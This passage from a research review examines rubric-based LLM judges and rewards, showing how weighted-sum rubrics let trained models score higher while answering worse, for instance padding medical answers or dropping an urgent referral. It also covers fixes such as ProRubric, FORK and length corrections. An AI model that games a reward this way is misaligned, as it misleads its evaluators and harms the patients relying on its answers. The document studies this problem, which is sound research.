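| QwQ-32B | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 69.3% |
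| o4-mini | 73.6% | 74.2% | 71.3% | 71.1% |

The rubric helped slightly on ordinary answers and hurt slightly on the fitted ones. The benchmark has 1,056 pairs, so o4-mini's loss amounts to only one or two pairs. The losses for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 are more suggestive, since each exceeded two percentage points, or about 21 pairs.

The paper describes reasoning models as more vulnerable to this problem. DeepSeek-R1 did lose more accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, its closest counterpart without a reasoning stage, which lost 0.9 points. But DeepSeek-R1 was still more accurate on the fitted answers, at 69.3% compared with 66.3%. A reasoning model may therefore be the better choice even if a misleading rubric reduces its accuracy more.

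A rubric describes what the judge should look for, but a poor answer can resemble that description. A rubric may therefore reduce surface bias from general polish while increasing bias from features that match its wording.

The number of criteria a judge checks at once can also affect how many faults it reports. In a role-play task, judges that checked all the criteria together found no more than about 15 faults, even when a dialogue contained 20. Checking each criterion separately removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

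### Which criteria leave the least room for surface bias

A criterion leaves the least room for surface bias when it asks for one specific statement and a strong judge applies it. Specific statements carry about half the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed. The remaining risk is that a judge accepts a related statement in place of the one the criterion asks for.

Compound criteria leave more room for error, but they are also the easiest to improve. Splitting the pregnancy criterion into one about plasma volume and another about dilution would stop the judge from giving credit for both when only one is present. Missing parts accounted for about a third of the false credit in the study, so splitting compound criteria could remove many errors. It wouldn't stop a judge from inferring unstated content or accepting a loose match.

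Criteria about quality or degree probably leave the most room for bias, as the pairwise tests suggested, but none of these studies tested that directly. One criterion in the medical rubrics, for example, asks for clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand, so the judge has to consider the style of the whole answer. Criteria about style and communication carry about 11% of the weight in those rubrics.

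Absence-based criteria have a different weakness. To confirm that an answer contains no medical errors, the judge must check every claim, and longer answers usually make more claims. If judges can find only a limited number of faults, as in the role-play task, a long answer with many errors may lose fewer points than it should. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was slightly stronger for criteria that describe faults, with the odds of a judging error about 8% higher.

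Some criteria don't need a language model, because a program can count words or check for commas without being influenced by the rest of the answer. Judges can be unreliable even on objective criteria. In the IFEval results, several judges passed most of the failures that a simple program could detect.

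## Why adding up criteria favours longer answers

The weighted sum can reward length even when every verdict is correct, because easy additions can make up for a serious omission.

### Regaining points with easy extras

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a rubric for grading answers to a patient who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The most important advice is to get urgent medical care. A short answer might read: "Go to an emergency department now. Neck strain is common after a collision, but you could also have internal bleeding."

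The table shows scores for that answer and two altered versions. Both altered versions drop the first sentence. The second also opens by restating that the pain followed a car accident and ends with a list of warning signs, such as fainting or a swollen abdomen. Four of the criteria and their points come from the real rubric, which has 32. The 10 points for urgent care are an assumption.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Referral dropped | Referral dropped, extras added |
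|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get urgent medical care | 10 | met | not met | not met |
| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met | met |
| Describes neck strain as common after a collision | 7 | met | met | met |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | not met | not met | met |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | not met | not met | met |
| Score (sum ÷ 44) | | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

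Dropping the referral lowers the score by 0.23, and the two extras raise it by 0.41. The third answer therefore gets the highest score without referring the patient to hospital, even though the verdict on every criterion is correct.

Training pushes a model towards answers like the third one. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $i$. If all the weights are positive, the expected score is

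$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by one percentage point adds the same amount to the score however difficult the criterion is. Recognising an emergency takes clinical judgement that a small model may not have, but almost any model can restate the question. The simplest way to raise the score is therefore to meet the easy criteria.

The edits to medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show the same incentive in a real reward. Naming one extra item raised an answer's score by 7.3 points out of 100, and adding a substantive passage that nobody had asked for raised it by 22.7. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. If these effects simply add, deleting an answer's most important advice and naming one more item could still raise its score by about six points.

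### Most criteria ask for something to be included

Easy points lengthen answers only if adding text earns them. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

The table shows the main kinds of criterion. The last two columns give the share of each kind that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, satisfied before and after training on medical rubrics. The judge during training was GPT-OSS-120B, one of the more accurate candidates in the earlier comparison.

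| Kind of criterion | Type | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific statement | presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style | presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
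| Leaves something out | absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

After training, the model satisfied 42.5% of the presence-based criteria overall, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence-based criteria, down from 51.6%. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

An extra sentence can meet a presence-based criterion but rarely undoes one already met, because a fact stays stated even if more text follows. On absence-based criteria, an extra sentence can lower the score but not raise it. When presence-based criteria carry about ten times as much weight as absence-based ones, adding a sentence usually raises the expected score. Style criteria are a partial exception, since more text can make an answer less clear.

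Scores rose most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, many of which a model can satisfy with one stock sentence. They rose less on specific statements, which require the right fact, than on the other factual criteria. This order is expected if models learned to earn the easiest points first. But specific statements are weighted so heavily that they account for nearly half of the total gain, which means much of the extra text did contain facts the rubrics required.

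### The preference reverses without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had their panel of three stronger models compare the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

On 432 prompts, a majority of the judges picked a winner under both methods. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The opposite happened on 8.

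The judges working without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A general bias in the three judges toward long answers can't explain the reversal, because it would have helped the trained model in both comparisons, just as a bias toward short answers would have hurt it in both. The judges and the answers stayed the same, so the difference must come from what the judges had to assess. Longer answers could also have earned some undeserved credit on individual criteria, but these judges rarely disagreed about a criterion, so such errors probably account for little of the reversal.

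The comparison without a rubric is not neutral, however. Its prompt instructs the judge to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A prompt that didn't mention padding might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model.

The loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to the prompt, because Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted and checked individual claims. Among answers to the same prompt from eight stages of training, those that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to be longer ($r = 0.53$) and to contain more false claims ($r = 0.20$). The proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of these criteria satisfied ($r = -0.01$). Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

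All of this evidence is correlational. Length, coverage and the number of claims all rose during training, and quantities that rise together will correlate even if none causes the others. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest experiments that change the weights or add criteria that penalise specific faults. They also had only enough computing power for one training run per configuration.

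The pattern was weaker in the same model's answers to HealthBench questions. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on absence-based criteria, partly because its physicians wrote penalties. The trained model won when graded with the rubric but lost when graded without it on 33.0% of the decided prompts, compared with 70.4% in the main test, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24. The more balanced rubrics may explain the difference, but the questions were also different and the answers grew less.

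### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, directly tests the effect of adding up verdicts by keeping the criteria the same and changing how their verdicts are combined. The main experiments train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical prompts, with three runs for each reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then grades the results on two measures. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, which cover, for example, whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

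Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

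The paper's remedy, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if everything in it holds. This is conjunctive grouping. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a fault means avoiding it. Each group $k$ also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit. Let $f_k$ be 1 if the answer triggers that clause. The score is then

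$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,(1-f_k)\prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in k} |w_i|$$

In the car accident example, suppose the criteria on urgent care, warning signs and the accident form one group worth 28 points, and the other two criteria form a group about causes worth 16. All three answers in the table now score 16/44, or 0.36, so the extras don't raise the score without the referral. Adding the referral to the third answer would raise its score to 1.00. The drawback of this rule is that the short answer gets no credit for making the right decision.

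The change in incentives is easiest to see from the probabilities. If the criteria hold independently of one another, and leaving failure clauses aside, the value of making criterion $i$ more likely is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in k,\ j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose the model refers the patient 10% of the time and meets each of the other two criteria in the emergency group 90% of the time. Under the weighted sum, meeting either the referral or the warning-signs criterion ten percentage points more often adds 0.023 to the expected score. With grouping, the same increase adds 0.052 for the referral but only 0.006 for the warning signs.

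Failure clauses penalise faults that no criterion mentions. None of the five criteria forbids telling the patient to rest and wait until tomorrow. But in the real rubric, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and adding more text cannot recover those points.

Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into groups and rewrites them once. The judge then reads a description of each group and gives the whole group one verdict, so no program has to multiply separate verdicts. The score still adds up the points from each group. The full car accident rubric has four groups, worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. An answer that fails the 59-point emergency group can still earn 174 of the 233 points, a score of 0.75.

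### What restored appropriateness

The table compares the main variants after medical training. "Grouped, same wording" keeps every criterion word for word and has no failure clauses.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
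| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Grouped, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, even though the answers stayed much longer than those written under the halved limit. The content that the reward encourages therefore matters separately from the length of the answer.

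The paper goes further and calls length the vehicle of the problem, not its cause. This is less certain, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In another run, the researchers kept the weighted sum but strongly penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. Its answers averaged only 4,100 characters and scored 49.3 for appropriateness. The paper attributes this to the model having learned very little, which its coverage score of 28.4 supports, but the result also fits the idea that shorter answers are more appropriate.

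Strict all-or-nothing groups don't seem essential. A single overall score for the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group. In all these variants, no criterion earns points on its own. The failure clauses made a difference of 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

Putting everything into one group worked about as well for appropriateness but lowered coverage to 33.5. During training, the model learns from differences in score among eight answers to the same prompt. With a single group, all eight answers received the same score in about two thirds of these sets, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

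Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics fail to penalise, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up criteria. One of the latter paper's own experiments supports both explanations. The researchers kept the sum but included one more criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. The paper doesn't count this as part of its method because the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The new criterion also carried a lot of weight, as much as an average ProRubric group.

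The drop in appropriateness after training on the weighted sum depends heavily on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna rank the different rewards in nearly the same order.

ProRubric still scores well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Without a rubric, judges disagree about which of the two is better in medicine. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80.2% of the pairs where it picked a winner, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33.1%.

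### Other subjects give different results

The researchers also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare subjects, they used four general criteria for appropriateness, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and includes only useful material. The last two columns show how often a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

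| Subject | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and its appropriateness rose. Both also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. A weighted sum therefore doesn't always make answers worse overall.

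In science, judgements made without a rubric depended heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always chose the trained model's answer, while GPT-5.6-luna nearly always chose the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did notice the repetition in the trained answers. In the pairs where it preferred the trained answer, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers on the criterion about unnecessary material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained ones. It apparently considered the added completeness worth the length. Judges without a rubric are a useful check on rubric scores, but they can't settle which answer is better when that depends on how much detail the reader wants.

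Part of the difference between subjects may come from the criteria. Naming an item without explaining it earned 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, 1.3 in writing and nothing in science, where a criterion might require a full derivation. But adding unrequested substance earned at least 10 points in every subject. It earned 18.9 in writing, yet training improved the answers there, an exception for which the paper has no firm explanation. The science rubrics were also much shorter and included negative weights, and four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

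### Counting the sentences an answer doesn't need

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that rubric coverage works like recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the answer that is worth including. Their reward, FORK, published in October 2026, combines recall and precision.

To measure precision, a language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings and headings. It then matches each unit to the criteria that the unit helps to meet. Every criterion has one credit, which its matching units share equally:

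$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

Here $m_{ji}$ is 1 if unit $i$ contributes to criterion $j$, and $K_j$ is the number of units that do. Criteria with no matching units add nothing. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that answer. If the threshold is 1 and an answer gives the same list of warning signs twice, each copy gets half a credit and neither counts as necessary.

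The model separately checks whether each unit is factually correct. Precision $P$ is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with coverage $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives coverage more influence. With $\beta = 1$, the third answer in the car accident table would score 0.87, because its coverage is 0.77 and all three of its sentences help to meet a criterion. Adding six sentences that met no criterion would cut precision to a third and the score to 0.47, but would not change the weighted sum.

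In this example, the short answer that sends the patient to hospital would score only 0.74 under FORK, less than the third answer, because coverage is still a weighted sum. FORK discourages padding, but a model can still miss an important criterion and make up the score by meeting easier ones, as long as every sentence contributes.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same small model as Mahmoud and colleagues on the same collection of medical rubrics. GPT-5.4 compared the trained model with the untrained one without seeing a rubric, and the win rate is how often it preferred the trained model.

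| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
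| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The paper's main result is an increase in win rate from 10.6% with OnlineRubrics, the best coverage-based reward, to 68.0%. The ordinary coverage reward had a win rate of 3.1%. In one answer, the model trained with this reward signed off with "Stay well!" and then started answering the same question again, several times.

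FORK also had a higher win rate than ordinary coverage on HealthBench (74.1% compared with 7.1%) and in science with $\beta = 1.25$ (61.5% compared with 38.6%). On ResearchQA, a set of research questions where breadth is valuable, its win rate was again higher (67.1% compared with 16.1%), but its coverage was lower (58.9 compared with 64.4).

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested putting more weight on absence-based criteria, or adding general criteria that demand necessary and correct content, but both changes barely helped. This is probably because such criteria are all or nothing. An answer with one false statement fails "contains no errors", and further false statements don't lower its score on that criterion, whereas precision falls with each bad sentence. The one added criterion that helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had an unusually large weight, so weight may matter as well.

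The win rates need some caution because the judge used the same prompt as Mahmoud and colleagues, which favours concise and accurate answers, and FORK trains for much the same qualities. When Ryu and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different prompt, FORK's medical win rate rose to 84.8%. A simpler version, which just asks a model whether each sentence is necessary, reached 84.6% under that prompt, after trailing by 24 points under the original. The benefit of measuring precision looks solid, but the credit system's advantage over the simpler version depends on the judge's instructions.

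### A rubric reward that didn't lengthen answers

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against its rubrics did not lengthen answers and in some settings shortened them. Its reward still adds up separate verdicts, so adding up criteria doesn't necessarily produce longer answers.

They condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant criteria $\mathcal{C}$, and the reward is the average of their scores:

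$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} s_c$$

A criterion scores +1 if it describes a virtue the answer has, −1 if it describes a fault the answer has, and 0 otherwise. Every selected criterion has the same weight. Models trained this way performed about as well on the original physician-written rubrics as models trained directly on those rubrics.

Several differences could explain why the answers didn't grow:

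- **General criteria:** The car accident rubric has 32 items, many of them separate facts that an answer can collect one by one. A criterion about faithfulness doesn't offer more points for each additional fact.
- **Penalties:** An invented detail can cost a full point, which makes extra claims riskier.
- **The task:** Summarising laboratory results or writing a clinical note gives an answer a natural scope. "What could be the cause of this?" leaves room for a long list.
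- **The training method:** Yang and colleagues included a penalty for moving away from the original model and put the selected criteria in the model's prompt. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty of the first kind kept answers short only when it was strong, and at lower settings they still exceeded 12,000 characters.

General criteria seem the most plausible explanation because they remove the long list of easy points, but no experiment has separated these factors. A direct test would train the same model on the same tasks with the same penalty, once with general criteria and once with a long list of specific ones, and compare answer lengths.

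Shorter answers also don't prove that a model has stopped collecting easy points. Yang and colleagues warn that it could still rely on stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers, and a disclaimer adds only a sentence.

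## Correcting scores for length and formatting

FORK and ProRubric change the reward before training. Anyone comparing finished models can instead correct the scores after grading, by estimating how much length or formatting adds to a score and subtracting that amount. The estimate usually includes points that longer answers earned as well as undeserved credit.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known correction comes from pairwise judging. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, where the judge compares a model $m$ with a baseline $b$. For instruction $x$,

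$$P(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta\ell}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 becomes 50%. The first difference, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general gap in quality between the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra length has little further effect. The last term adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly that difficulty affects each model.

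To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero for every instruction and average the resulting probabilities. This estimates how often GPT-4 would choose the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. For example, if the quality and difficulty terms sum to zero and the length term is 0.6, the regression predicts a win 65% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers that to 50%.

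In a test of the correction, the baseline model was told to be concise or verbose. Its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4 favored long answers more than Arena voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because those voters may favor long answers too.

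### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators later corrected their own ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) describe the method, style control, in *Does Style Matter?* The site already estimated a strength $\beta$ for each model, such that the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. Style control adds four features of the answers:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k f_k$$

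The features $f_k$ compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then put on a common scale. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised the odds of winning by about 28%, compared with about 3% for lists. When length was left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of formatting came from the fact that formatted answers tended to be longer.

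That result describes human voters. Most of Soumik's language-model judges strongly preferred markdown even when the content was the same, so correcting their scores might require much larger formatting terms.

Style control lowered the rankings of GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini and raised those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Li and colleagues warn that the coefficients may not be causal, since a longer answer can also be better, for example when it works through a problem step by step.

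### A charge for length on HealthBench

Both methods compare two answers. A rubric score belongs to a single answer, so a correction needs some other reference length. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of clinicians' conversations, uses 2,000 characters:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - c\,(\text{characters} - 2{,}000), \qquad c = 0.0000294$$

An answer of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the 2,000-character reference length and loses 0.071, so a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.53. Answers shorter than the reference gain at the same rate, so one of 1,000 characters gains 0.029.

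OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for the length penalty. Longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, and unnecessary length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians. According to the card, models' prompts contain no details of the penalty.

It also reports a separate correction slope for each of the older HealthBench sets. On a 100-point scale, the correction for 500 extra characters subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on the original HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations. The deduction is 0.20 points on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed on.

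The slope for Hard is almost 20 times the slope for Consensus. A difference in how many points extra text can earn would more easily explain this gap than a general bias toward long answers in the judge. This is only indirect evidence that the rubric matters more than the judge, because scores near the maximum could also flatten the slope.

The table gives OpenAI's results for eight of its models.

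| Model | Professional: raw | Professional: adjusted | Professional: characters | HealthBench: raw | HealthBench: adjusted | HealthBench: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2,904 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 3,400 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 2,645 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 3,308 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 2,275 |
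| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 57.7 | 3,618 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 2,285 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 55.7 | 3,389 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 1,930 |

On HealthBench Professional, the correction does not change the order of the eight models. On the original HealthBench, it moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. GPT-5.1 loses 13.3 points, while only 8.8 points separate the best raw score from the worst, so its rank depends almost entirely on the slope. If OpenAI had applied the smaller Professional slope to the same results, GPT-5.1 would have come fourth.

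Vellum, a software company, lists an adjusted score of 63.4 on HealthBench Professional for GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. The same adjusted score could come from a 2,000-character answer with a raw score of 63.4 or a 4,500-character answer with a raw score of about 70.8. To tell these apart, readers also need the raw score or the length. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives both.

### Asking one model for short and long answers

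Researchers can estimate the slope of score against length by having the same model write at different lengths. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language medical benchmark, in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They say they drew on HealthBench Professional, which related scores to length at different levels of verbosity.

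The experiment used 284 standardised clinical scenarios, which state the question and supply the relevant facts, and 122 real-world scenarios based on complete laboratory reports. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered every scenario three times, once with each of three prompts, which asked for a concise but complete interpretation, simply an interpretation, or a detailed interpretation. The median answer grew from about 506 characters with the concise prompt to 1,905 with the detailed prompt for DeepSeek, and from about 824 to 2,519 for Qwen.

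Physicians had written the criteria for each item, and GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model set to medium effort, judged each criterion as met or not met. The experiment is therefore more relevant to rubric grading than the pairwise length tests are.

An answer's score was the share of available points it earned, or zero if it contained any listed safety-critical error. Longer answers scored higher in every combination of model and scenario, even though each extra claim could introduce such an error.

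| Model and scenarios | Points gained per 1,000 characters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, standardised | 7.9 | 5.6–10.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, standardised | 4.2 | 2.4–6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, real-world | 5.2 | 3.3–7.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, real-world | 5.7 | 3.3–8.3 |

The average is about 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. HealthBench Professional deducts 2.9 points for the same number of characters, but the two figures aren't comparable because a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a letter of the alphabet.

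Zhao and colleagues then used the average slope to correct the scores of ten models' normal answers for length. They took the median length of those answers as the reference, which was 1,151 characters for standardised scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. The real-world ranking didn't change. In the standardised scenarios, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers, fell from second place to fourth, swapping with Kimi-K3. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro swapped fifth and sixth.

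These changes at the top don't depend on the exact slope. Doubao led Kimi by only 1.1 points before the correction and wrote over 1,200 more characters per answer, so a deduction of about one point per 1,000 characters would have reversed their order. All four intervals in the table lie well above that.

Zhao and colleagues note that the slope combines the effects of length and content, because a request for detail changes what a model writes as well as how much. The slope also comes from two models and may not apply to the other eight. They therefore call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis and say that the adjustment does not remove the influence of length.

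### Regression on ordinary answers or a controlled experiment

A simple regression across models would not require generating extra answers, but it can correct scores in the wrong direction. In OpenAI's results on HealthBench Professional, a straight line fitted to the eight raw scores predicts a score 5.7 points lower for each extra 1,000 characters, so correcting with that line would reward models for writing more. The slope is probably negative because OpenAI's newest models are better and also write fairly concisely, while GPT-5.1 wrote the longest answers and scored worst.

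The same calculation on the original HealthBench gives a gain of 4.0 points per 1,000 characters, while OpenAI deducts 6.0. Eight models are too few to estimate either slope reliably, but the sign of the slope shouldn't depend on which models are in the table.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval and style control avoid the worst of this problem by giving each model its own quality term, so they estimate the effect of length from differences between answers after allowing for which models wrote them. Both use real answers to real prompts, and they can account for formatting with almost no extra work.

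Regression corrections for length don't account for why one answer is longer than another. A model may write more on a question because it has learned more about the subject, and the regression will then attribute some of the resulting improvement in score to length.

An experiment like the one by Zhao and colleagues keeps the model and questions the same, so neither can explain the slope. The content of the extra text is still uncertain. DeepSeek may respond to "detailed" by adding relevant findings, while another model may repeat itself, so the two would need different corrections. Each line is also fitted to only three averages, too few to show much about whether the relationship is linear.

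### Real completeness and easy points

A fixed length penalty treats all text alike. On HealthBench Professional, an additional 500 characters raise the corrected score only if they add more than 1.47 points before the correction. Content that the rubric anticipates will often do so. A useful warning that the rubric omits adds no points, and its length still lowers the score, so the correction can penalise completeness.

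The right length also depends on the request. A clinician who asks for a full discharge letter needs more text than one who asks for a single dose, but the formula uses 2,000 characters for both. This distorts rankings less than individual scores, because all the models have to write the letter. It matters most when one model includes necessary details that the others leave out.

At the other extreme, the length penalty is far too small to stop a model from collecting easy points. In the car accident example, the answer that omitted the hospital referral but added two easy extras scored 0.77, while the short answer with the referral scored 0.59. At the HealthBench Professional rate, the worse answer would have to be about 6,200 characters longer for the two scores to be equal. Its two extra sentences might add 200 characters, which would lower its score by 0.006.

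The slope is an average over all the text that models add when they write more, including text that doesn't raise the score. A single sentence that meets a heavily weighted criterion raises the score by many times that average, so the correction discourages filler but barely reduces the incentive to restate the question or list warning signs. Changes to the reward itself are more promising for that problem.

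The length correction is a straight line fitted to answers of normal length, so it also can't be trusted far outside that range. If the bonus applies at every length, an empty answer gains 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional, 12.0 on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. By comparison, GPT-5.1's full answers earned an adjusted 25.4 on HealthBench Hard.

### Writing to the favoured length

Developers can also use a published length-correction formula to decide how long their systems' answers should be. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report that they added a length target to their multi-step clinical system, built on Google's Gemini models, because of the HealthBench Professional length penalty.

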